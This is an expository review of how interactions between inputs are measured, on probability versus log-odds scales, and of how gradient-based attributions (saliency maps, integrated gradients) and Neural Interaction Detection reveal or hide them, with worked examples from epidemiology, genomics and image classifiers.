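Masking does not depend on the scale in this way. If the environment changes the risk for one genotype but not for another, the same is true in log-odds, or on any other scale that keeps the risks in the same order. Interactions that reverse the direction of an effect also persist on all these scales. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026) gives exclusive-or as an example.

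### Choosing a scale

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, show that even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. In their data, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent with neither risk factor, 0.67 percent with asbestos exposure alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.50 percent with both. The interaction contrast is +2.99 percentage points in probability but −0.22 in log-odds.

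Probabilities are a better scale than log-odds for deciding whom to help first. In another example, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2 to 5 percent in people without a gene variant and from 4 to 10 percent in people with it. A hundred doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. On the log-odds scale, the drug's effect differs between the groups by only about 0.03, which would suggest that the variant hardly matters.

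Log-odds are more convenient for fitting models and, as with the infertility data, for studies in which researchers choose the proportion of patients. In the lung cancer example, suppose that 0.5 percent of the population had the disease and researchers recruited equal numbers of patients and healthy people. The four probabilities in their sample would be about 18, 57, 66 and 90 percent. The contrast in probabilities would change from +2.99 to −15 points, while the log-odds contrast would stay at −0.22. The risk curves that Günther and colleagues plotted are for samples of this kind. In masking model 1, the curve for people with no copies rises from 32 to 75 percent in the sample, but from 5 to 25 percent in the population.

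Such a study can still recover the sign of the interaction in population risk if the disease is rare in every group. VanderWeele and Knol take the odds ratio for both factors together, subtract the two separate odds ratios and add 1. For lung cancer this gives 42.8 − 8.7 − 6.1 + 1 = 29, which is positive, as is the contrast in probability.

It is harder to say which scale reflects the biology. The 2009 study took additive risks as a sign of biological independence. In *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) mention arguments for that view but consider the question open. They add that neither the data nor the fit of a model can determine the right scale. According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism.

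Economists have had a similar argument. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 72 economics articles with interaction terms in nonlinear models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly. They judge correctness by the effect on the probability. Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, objects that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is what scale to measure interactions on. In his example, the success rate is 60 percent with neither treatment, 80 percent with only the first and 30 percent with only the second. Without an interaction, the rate with both would be 50 percent if effects add in probability, 40 percent if they multiply and about 53 percent if they add in log-odds.

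VanderWeele and Knol recommend checking both scales, as do Whitcomb and Naimi. With a trained network this takes little extra work, since the same four predictions give both contrasts.

### Plotting the predictions for each genotype

Günther and colleagues showed the interactions by plotting predicted risk against the environmental factor, with a separate curve for each genotype. With one gene and one environmental factor, these three curves show the whole function. The researchers mentioned generalised weights only as one possible way to estimate an input's effect, and called for more research on interpreting trained networks.

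Plotting the generalised weight of the environmental factor for each genotype alongside these plots would have distinguished masking model 1 from the network for the real data. The probability curves have different slopes in both cases. In the masking model, the generalised weight would rise and fall with u for people with no copies and stay at zero for everyone else. In the real-data network, it would follow the same horizontal line for all three genotypes.

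Neither kind of plot is practical when there are thousands of variants and the analyst doesn't know which ones to combine. *Considerations in the search for epistasis* (2024) notes that deep networks can capture interactions implicitly, but that describing them explicitly takes further steps, which researchers may still have to develop. Some researchers instead give each variant a single attribution score. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025), these scores detected all the simulated variants with additive effects and some of those with epistatic effects. But a variant's high score does not show which other variant it interacts with.

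## Gradient attributions in image classifiers and other deep networks

Even in black and white, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, too many for an analyst to plot one at a time. Explanations of image classifiers are therefore usually heatmaps, in which each pixel's brightness shows its attribution score for one prediction. The simplest heatmaps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, evaluated at the image being classified.

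### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated such maps for a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. For each class c the network computes a score, S, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. Near a given image, the score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and the coefficients are the derivatives of S. The saliency of a pixel is the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values:

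M = max(|∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green|, |∂S/∂blue|)

One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives by the chain rule. Like generalised weights, these derivatives avoid the flattening caused by converting scores into probabilities, but hidden units can still saturate.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the network's output to be most sensitive to pixels on the object it had recognised. They tested this in a 2013 competition to locate objects in images, where their method had an error rate of 46.4 percent. The winner's error rate was 29.9 percent, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on class labels, not on object locations. Their method also relied on a colour-segmentation program, which extended the most sensitive regions to cover whole objects.

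A saliency map can show which pixels a network is sensitive to, but not whether those pixels interact. It contains only the derivatives at one point, without their signs, and an additive function, which has no interactions, can always match those derivatives.

### Gradient times input and saturation

In a linear model, analysts often multiply each coefficient by the value of its input, because the products add up to the prediction apart from the intercept. Gradient times input does the same with derivatives:

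Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient is the list of sensitivities at a point. Multiplying each sensitivity by its input removes the dependence on the size of the units, which made age look unimportant in the infertility network. The product still depends on where the input's zero is, so converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit would change its score.

Saturation is a more serious problem. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, they produce the whole output of 1, which would be 0 if both were 0. But both sensitivities are zero, because a small change in either input leaves the sum above 1. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentions gradient times input as a way to address saturation, but here it multiplies each input of 1 by a gradient of zero, so both inputs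 still score zero.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input version of this example to argue for taking derivatives along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The integrated gradient of input i is

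IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In words, the score is the average sensitivity along the path, multiplied by the total change in the input.

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Each sensitivity is 1 during the first half of the path, while the sum is below 1, and 0 during the second half. Each sensitivity therefore averages ½ over the path, so each input gets a score of ½, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

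The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the difference in output between its ends. In practice, analysts approximate the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 points, and can check the accuracy by comparing the total of the scores with f(x) − f(x′).

Integrated gradients also depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks with the same outputs get the same scores. This is not true of Olden's connection weight method. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several such proofs and supports the method's special status, but adds that the proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

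The method has helped find faults in networks. In a network that predicted molecular activity, several atoms received identical scores although they had different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

### Three functions with the same scores

Completeness requires integrated gradients to distribute the whole change in output among the inputs, including any part that appears only when inputs change together. For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, the derivative with respect to x₁ at a fraction α of the way along the path is αx₂. Its average over the path is x₂/2, so x₁ and x₂ each receive a score of x₁x₂/2.

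At (2, 3), for example, the product is 6 and each input gets an attribution of 3. The additive function 1.5x₁ + x₂ has the same value and attributions there, but setting x₁ to zero would lower it by only 3, while the product would fall by 6.

The saturation example has the opposite problem, as a comparison at (1, 1) shows:

| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
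| Output with only one input at 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to each input at (1, 1) | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradient of each input | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction contrast | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With yes-or-no inputs, the first function is a logical "or", which needs only one input to be yes, and the last is a logical "and", which needs both. The integrated gradients are the same for all three functions. The plain sensitivities differ, but they are derivatives at a single point, so they cannot identify an interaction either.

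In the infertility network, one induced and one spontaneous abortion together add about 2.8 to the log-odds for a woman aged 32 with two previous pregnancies, compared with the same woman with no abortions. With no abortions as the baseline, integrated gradients assign 1.1 of this increase to the induced abortion and 1.7 to the spontaneous one. On its own, the induced abortion would add only 0.2 and the spontaneous one 0.6. The remaining 2.0 is the interaction contrast, which the method divides between the two scores without indicating that it has done so.

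The division of credit can depend on the path. For the product at (1, 1), raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₂ all the credit, because the output does not change until x₂ does. The reverse order gives x₁ all the credit. For any function of two inputs, the difference between an input's scores under these two orders is exactly the interaction contrast. An additive function gives the same scores on every path. An analyst can therefore detect the interaction by comparing paths, but not from the scores on one path or an average over several.

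The Shapley value, the basis of SHAP, averages an input's effect over all orders in which the inputs can be switched from their baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with integrated gradients on min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), and call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. The score of 0 does not mean that the output is independent of x₂, since setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

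Scores for many predictions would contain more information than scores for one. In an additive function, an input's integrated gradient depends only on its own value and its baseline. In the product x₁x₂, the score of x₁ at x₁ = 1 is ½ when x₂ is 1 and 1 when x₂ is 2. Plotting the scores against the input's value would show this spread, as with generalised weights, but a single heatmap cannot because it explains only one image. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that "we have not addressed the interactions between the input features". Integrated Hessians, a later method, was designed to fill this gap using second derivatives.

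### Randomisation checks

A heatmap can look convincing simply because it shows the outline of the object. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change. In the second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels.

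The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation failed. It changes the chain rule by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

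Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, starting from the top layers. A bird's outline remained visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply the derivatives by the input, so even random derivatives produce a noisy version of the image.

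Replying to an earlier version of this work, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, attributed its result to two choices in the analysis, dropping the signs of the scores and including black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in every network, which makes the rankings look alike. When they left those pixels out, the correlation of the absolute scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They found a similar correlation, 0.424 on average, when they multiplied the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. They argued only that the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

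Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a broader objection to the randomisation check. They covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with blurred patches and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than gradients and integrated gradients on this test, although it did worse on the randomisation check. One reason is that the check favours noisy maps. A map of random numbers explains nothing, but it gets an excellent score because it changes completely each time it is recalculated.

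Randomising the upper layers also leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the patch stays irrelevant however the upper layers change, and a faithful map should still leave it dark. Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Even a failure can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained networks to recognise one of them, and guided backpropagation then passed the check.

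*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which scores travel back through a network rather than the finished maps. The routes differ between trained and randomised networks even where the maps look similar. But neither comparison tests for interactions, because randomising the weights also changes the derivatives of an additive network, which has no interactions.

### The impossibility theorems

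In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) ask what users can infer about a network's behaviour from attribution scores. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, for an additive function, it gives each input the score that input would get if its part of the function stood alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients and gradient times input are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

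The theorem concerns how the output changes when one input moves within a given distance of its current value while the others stay fixed. For example, would a higher income raise an applicant's chance of getting a loan, or does a watermark affect the diagnosis from an X-ray? The theorem requires a baseline outside this range and a class of possible models that includes certain piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

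Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the input's score can guarantee better results than random guessing. For any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, two models can differ in this way and still have the same score. This result concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so the scores may still be informative for some networks.

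An example with a single input shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions x and 3x − 2x² both rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. The plain derivative distinguishes them, because at x = 1 it is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that gradients can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input.

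They also tested real networks, because training might favour functions for which the scores work better. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per network, they moved one input at a time up or down by as much as 10 percent of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images.

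The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because the tests changed individual pixels, while people usually look at regions. For users with a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and recalculating the output. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms, if there is a limit on how steep the model can be. Varying the pixels jointly can also reveal effects that appear only when several change, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

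### Failures with and without interactions

The theorem's one-input example has no interaction, so even a method that handled interactions perfectly could still fail in this way. The cause is curvature between the baseline and the input. When the user instead asks what would happen if an input returned to its baseline value, the integrated gradient gives the exact answer for any additive function, however curved. Apart from numerical error, a wrong answer to that question must therefore come from an interaction, as in the product and the saturation example.

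A test that removes one input at a time can mislead when inputs interact. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), removing either input from (1, 1) changes nothing, so both scores of ½ would appear to be wrong, even though removing both inputs takes the output to zero. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) used such a test on networks that plan vehicle routes. With plain gradients, disturbing the location with the highest score changed the network's decision in roughly half of the steps. Integrated gradients and another method, DeepLIFT, did almost equally well, but the three methods highlighted different kinds of input. Similar results on a removal test therefore do not show that methods agree on the explanation.

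The derivatives of deep networks can also be noisy, varying erratically between almost identical images even when the predictions barely change. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps. For the product x₁x₂, the average sensitivities are still x₂ and x₁, so smoothing does not reveal the interaction. VarGrad instead takes the variance of the maps over the noisy copies. This variance responds to changes in the derivatives but, like the summaries in NeuralSens, does not distinguish interaction from curvature.

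The choice of baseline causes other errors. Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to an input that equals its baseline, so with a black baseline, an object's black pixels get no credit. The path from the baseline to the input can also pass through points unlike any real example. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of molecular networks whose logic is known, traces some misleading integrated gradients to small disturbances along the path, which spread from unit to unit until they reach the output and produce a spike in the gradient.

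Correlated inputs can make gradients hard to interpret even in a linear network. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus background brightness, and x₂ is the background brightness alone. The network x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. Its sensitivity to x₂ is −1, although x₂ contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) built image tests with such backgrounds to measure how often explanations highlight them. Whether highlighting x₂ is a mistake depends on whether the explanation is meant to show which inputs the network uses or which inputs predict the signal on their own.

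If two inputs are nearly identical, training may also produce networks that predict equally well but differ in which of the two they rely on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each network, stable across networks, and complete. The proof does not require an interaction. Averaging the rankings over several networks can make them more stable, but the average no longer faithfully describes any one network.

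Recent tests give gradients some support as a practical tool. *Pando* (2026) examined 720 fine-tuned models to see which methods help predict a model's behaviour. Only gradient-based attribution consistently improved on predictions made from examples of the model's behaviour alone. However, a method can improve predictions by finding the relevant inputs without revealing how they combine.

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025), gradient-based methods handled larger formulas containing exclusive-or better than methods based on Shapley values. The networks predicted every formula with 100 percent accuracy, so prediction errors cannot explain the difference. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) found that every attribution method it tested violated some reasonable expectations on logical functions, and that exclusive-or was often difficult.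 Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns zero to both inputs of exclusive-or at (1, 1), although changing either one would change the output from 0 to 1.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* suggests that exclusive-or is rare in many applications, which may explain why heatmaps often locate objects well. Its rarity does not rule out problems with simpler interactions. A network might recognise a bicycle only when it detects two wheels, or recognise a cat from either its face or its tail. Integrated gradients can divide the score equally between the two parts in both cases, even though hiding one part would stop the network from recognising the bicycle and would not affect its recognition of the cat.

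## Finding interacting inputs from the weights: Neural Interaction Detection

Heatmaps and Garson's and Olden's methods score inputs individually, but an interaction involves at least two inputs. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Michael Tsang, Dehua Cheng and Yan Liu therefore score pairs and larger groups. Like Garson's and Olden's methods, their Neural Interaction Detection (NID) uses only the connection weights, but it compares the weights of different inputs into the same hidden unit instead of adding up each input's weights separately.

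### Where inputs can interact

A network's output is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. Suppose no hidden unit receives signals from both x₁ and x₂, either directly or through earlier layers. Each unit in the last layer then depends on at most one of the two, so the output is the sum of a part without x₁ and a part without x₂, which means the two inputs do not interact. Two inputs can therefore interact only if some hidden unit receives signals from both. That unit must also have a nonlinear activation function, because a weighted sum alone cannot create an interaction.

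Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove this for groups of any size. They define a group of inputs as interacting if the function can't be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. For example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) has an interaction between x₁ and x₂ and another among x₂, x₃ and x₄. A group can interact only if every smaller group inside it does too. In three-input exclusive-or, each pair interacts because fixing the third input leaves a two-input exclusive-or or its negation.

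The proof requires the output to be a plain weighted sum, so for a network that predicts a probability, the proof applies to the log-odds, not to the probability itself.

In practice, the proof rules out few interactions, because almost all the weights in a trained network are nonzero and every unit therefore combines all the inputs. Inputs combined in a unit may still not interact, because two units can cancel each other, as σ(x₁ − x₂) and σ(x₂ − x₁) do when their output weights are equal. Tsang, Cheng and Liu consider such an exact cancellation highly unlikely in a trained network, but they still need a measure of strength to separate important interactions from trivial ones.

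### The algorithm

The first step is to calculate how much each unit in the first hidden layer can influence the network's output. The analyst multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from the unit to the output, then adds up the products. With one hidden layer, the influence is the absolute value of the unit's output weight. This adaptation of Garson's algorithm gives an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with the unit's output, as long as no activation function is steeper than 1.

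The second step is to multiply this influence by the smallest absolute weight from the group of inputs into the unit. For a pair, adding the results over all the first-layer units gives the score

S(i, k) = Σⱼ rⱼ × min(|wᵢⱼ|, |wₖⱼ|)

where rⱼ is the influence of unit j. In the exclusive-or network discussed earlier, both inputs have weights of 10 into both hidden units, and the output weights are 10 and −10. The pair's score is 10 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 200, whereas Olden's scores for the two inputs were zero because the signs cancelled.

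Scoring every larger group would take too long, since 30 inputs form about a billion groups. NID instead sorts the inputs at each unit by absolute weight and scores only the top two, the top three and so on, which gives 29 candidates per unit. If the same group is a candidate at several units, NID adds up its strengths at those units.

The result is a ranking, which does not show how many of the groups are real interactions. To find a cut-off, Tsang, Cheng and Liu build a second model, the sum of one small network for each input and one for each of the top-ranked groups. They add groups until the model predicts new data as well as the original network.

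### Why the smallest weight

If one input has a weight of zero, the unit creates no interaction involving it, so the interaction strength should be zero. This rules out the arithmetic mean and the maximum of the weights. Tsang, Cheng and Liu also want the strength to respond less to the large weights than to the small ones. The remaining candidates were the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum, and in their tests the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one.

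They support this choice with a calculation for the rectified linear unit (ReLU) they use, which outputs max(0, z). They find the quadratic function that best fits max(0, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) when both inputs are between −1 and 1, and use its coefficient of x₁x₂ to measure the interaction. The absolute value of this coefficient is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller of |a₁| and |a₂|, so the minimum is a good approximation. However, the unit in this calculation has no intercept. With an intercept of 3, for example, a unit with two weights of 1 would never reach the flat part of its curve, so it would create no interaction.

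### Sparsity and single-input effects

NID works only if training keeps inputs that don't interact in separate hidden units. If one hidden unit represents both an interaction between x₁ and x₂ and part of the separate effect of x₄, then x₄ will seem to interact with both. Tsang, Cheng and Liu discourage this with a sparsity penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the training error, so that weights shrink towards zero unless they improve the predictions. In one version, they also add a small separate network for each input to model the effects that involve only that input.

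The separate networks can fit too much of the function. One test function contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), an interaction among three inputs. The separate networks approximated this term with three parabolas, one per input, which left little of the interaction for the main network to learn.

### Tests on known functions

Tsang, Cheng and Liu tested the method on ten functions of ten inputs, with 30,000 simulated observations for each function. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that an interacting pair gets a higher score than a non-interacting one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

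They compared NID with four other methods. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests pairs with linear models, and the hierarchical lasso selects product terms for a regression. RuleFit includes Friedman and Popescu's interaction statistic, which uses partial dependence. Additive Groves fits regression trees with and without a given interaction and compares them. The table shows four of the functions and the average over all ten:

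| Function | ANOVA | Hierarchical lasso | RuleFit | Additive Groves | NID | NID with separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₄ | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| F₅ | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F₆ | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F₇ | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Average of ten | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The separate networks improved detection on F₄ but worsened it on F₆, which contains the square root. NID's lead over Additive Groves comes mostly from a few functions, but NID was also orders of magnitude faster. In another test with 1,000 inputs, 950 of the roughly 500,000 pairs interacted, and NID reached an AUC of 0.984.

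NID did much worse on simulated data with 200 inputs in which, for example, a product of three inputs could appear without the products of all its pairs. It found only 19 to 30 percent of the true interactions, depending on their size. A competing method called Shooter found at least 96 percent, helped by its assumption that all interactions are products. NID also tends to report x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions, as a single interaction among three inputs. Correlated inputs can make it miss interactions or report false ones, as they can with other methods.

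### Tests on real data

On the California house prices, NID ranked longitude and latitude as the top pair. The α-curve for latitude could not identify this interaction.

Nobody knows the true interactions in such data, so Tsang, Cheng and Liu measured how much the detected groups improved predictions. They added the groups to a model without interactions, which predicted less well than the full network. For house prices, two groups were typically enough to close 99 percent of the gap. Twelve groups closed 99 percent for bicycle rentals, and 11 closed 98 percent for identifying Higgs bosons.

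This shows that the detected groups are sufficient for good predictions, but not that all of their members interact. A small network for three inputs can also learn an interaction between two of them, so unnecessary members would do little harm to the predictions. In a letter-recognition task, NID found a single group containing all 16 inputs, which closed the whole gap but explains very little because it includes every input.

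### The pair scores of the infertility network

The weights that Günther and Fritsch printed are enough to calculate NID's scores for the infertility network. Induced and spontaneous abortions have weights of −2.200 and −3.369 into hidden unit 1, whose output weight is −5.141. The unit therefore adds 5.141 × 2.200 = 11.31 to the pair's score. The scores for all six pairs are:

| Pair | From hidden unit 1 | From hidden unit 2 | Score | Score with age in decades |
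|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced and spontaneous | 11.31 | 0.09 | 11.40 | 11.40 |
| Parity and induced | 9.08 | 0.31 | 9.39 | 9.39 |
| Parity and spontaneous | 9.08 | 0.09 | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| Age and parity | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 6.73 |
| Age and induced | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 6.36 |
| Age and spontaneous | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 6.13 |

The top pair is the one with the interaction contrast of 2.21 in log-odds. Among larger groups, NID gives the highest score, 9.1, to the two kinds of abortion together with parity. This ranking is also correct, because the contrast between the two kinds of abortion shrinks as parity rises.

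The scores for age are misleading. More than half of the score for age and parity comes from hidden unit 2, which is saturated for every woman and creates no interaction. As with Olden's scores, changing this unit's output weight can change the ranking without changing any prediction. If the output weight were 100, age and parity would become the top pair, with a score of 26.6.

Age and spontaneous abortions have the lowest score, yet they interact strongly. For women with a parity of 1, the interaction contrast for a spontaneous abortion and an increase in age from 22 to 42 is 2.31 in log-odds, slightly more than for the two kinds of abortion. The score is low because age is measured in years. With age in decades, it would rise from 0.69 to 6.13.

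Tsang, Cheng and Liu would not have trained the network this way. In nine of their ten test functions, all inputs range from −1 to 1, so no input has a smaller weight merely because of its units. A sparsity penalty would probably also have shrunk the useless weights into hidden unit 2. But an analyst who applies NID to an existing network has no control over how it was trained.

### Equal scores for opposite interactions

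Some of the method's limits remain even with careful training. The following networks each have one ReLU and two yes-or-no inputs:

| Network | Output with neither input | With one | With both | NID score | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first network computes a logical "and", the second adds the inputs and the third computes a logical "or", but all three have the same NID score. NID takes absolute values, so the score doesn't show the direction of the interaction. It also ignores the intercepts, so the score doesn't depend on whether a unit bends within the range of the data. The absolute values also hide cancellation between units. For example, the exclusive-or network would still score 200 if its hidden units had equal intercepts, even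 though its prediction would then be constant.

NID can also miss an interaction entirely, because it detects only interactions between inputs that enter the same unit in the first hidden layer. Suppose one first-layer unit computes max(0, x₁), another computes max(0, x₂), and a second-layer unit adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. For inputs of 0 or 1, this is again a logical "and". The pair's score is zero because no first-layer unit receives both inputs. Tsang, Cheng and Liu restricted the search to the first layer to save time. Their tests suggest that this is usually enough in fully connected networks, and they planned to include later layers in future work.

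Even a correct NID score describes the network as a whole, so unlike generalised weights, it cannot show for which patients an interaction matters. NID is therefore most useful for choosing which pairs of inputs to examine with plots or interaction contrasts.

### Later tests of the method

*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces Persistence Interaction Detection, an algorithm that takes all the layers into account. It starts with an empty network and adds the connections from largest absolute weight to smallest. A group of inputs appears when a route connects it to the output, and disappears when another input joins it. Groups that last longer get higher scores.

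On the same ten functions, the new algorithm had an average AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.951 for NID, a small difference given the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues found that the strength of the sparsity penalty affected both methods. NID's results also changed when they retrained the networks. On one function its AUC was 0.97, whereas Tsang, Cheng and Liu had reported 0.83 for the same network design.

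Liu and colleagues also prove that a small change in the weights can change their score only slightly. This result is useful if training continues for a few more rounds, but it does not help when two networks make the same predictions with very different weights.

Two comparisons from 2025 tested NID on biological data. In *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, Van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025) used networks whose connections follow known links between gene variants and genes. In one set of simulations, two variants affected the disease only through their interaction. The accuracy measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the true pair always ranks first. NID scored 0.63 on average, a method based on second derivatives scored 0.68, and a method that changes one input and records how the attributions of the others respond scored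 0.70. All three did much better when the network predicted well, with NID reaching 0.89, so many of the failures probably began in training.

Van Hilten and colleagues then trained networks on data from 66,280 people, about half of whom had inflammatory bowel disease. NID's top pair was two variants in the gene NOD2, both already known to cause the disease. Variants with strong separate effects can also have large weights into a shared unit, so a high ranking alone does not show that two variants interact. The researchers therefore tested the leading pairs from all their methods with logistic regression and found statistically significant interactions in seven of them.

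*Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data* (Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on simulated antibodies, where certain combinations of amino acids determined whether an antibody bound to its target. Most methods, including NID, ranked an interacting pair first in more than 80 of 100 datasets, even with 1,000 sequences per dataset. Methods that use decision trees or logical rules were better at finding interactions among three amino acids. NID was by far the fastest method, and one of only two that could handle 100,000 sequences in a reasonable time.

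### Alternatives to analysing a finished network's weights

Tsang and his collaborators later developed methods that avoid some of these problems. One of them, Neural Interaction Transparency, divides the network into blocks and, during training, penalises blocks that use too many inputs, which limits the size of the interactions the network can learn (*An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, 2020).

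Another, Archipelago, uses predictions instead of weights, through the interaction contrasts that Tsang and colleagues relate to mixed second derivatives. According to *H-Sets* (2026), it scores a group by setting the group's inputs to their actual values, keeping the others at a baseline, and measuring the change in the output. For the 32-year-old woman in the integrated gradients example, the two abortions as a group would score 2.0 more in log-odds than the sum of their separate scores. This difference shows the size and direction of the interaction for her, and changing the units of age would not affect it.

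*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (November 2026) divides a network's output exactly among the routes from input to output, and examines how routes that raise the output combine with routes that lower it. The researchers applied the method to image classifiers and to a model of the mouse retina. It keeps the signs that NID discards, but it measures interactions between routes rather than between inputs, and one input can feed many routes.

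Changing the architecture can make it possible to compute interactions from the weights alone. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the formula for a bilinear layer, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums instead of applying a nonlinear function to one. If x₁ and x₂ have weights w₁ and w₂ in the first sum and v₁ and v₂ in the second, the unit's mixed second derivative is w₁v₂ + w₂v₁, whatever the values of the inputs. For example, the unit (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂) computes exclusive-or for yes-or-no inputs. Its mixed second derivative is 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −2, which equals the interaction contrast.

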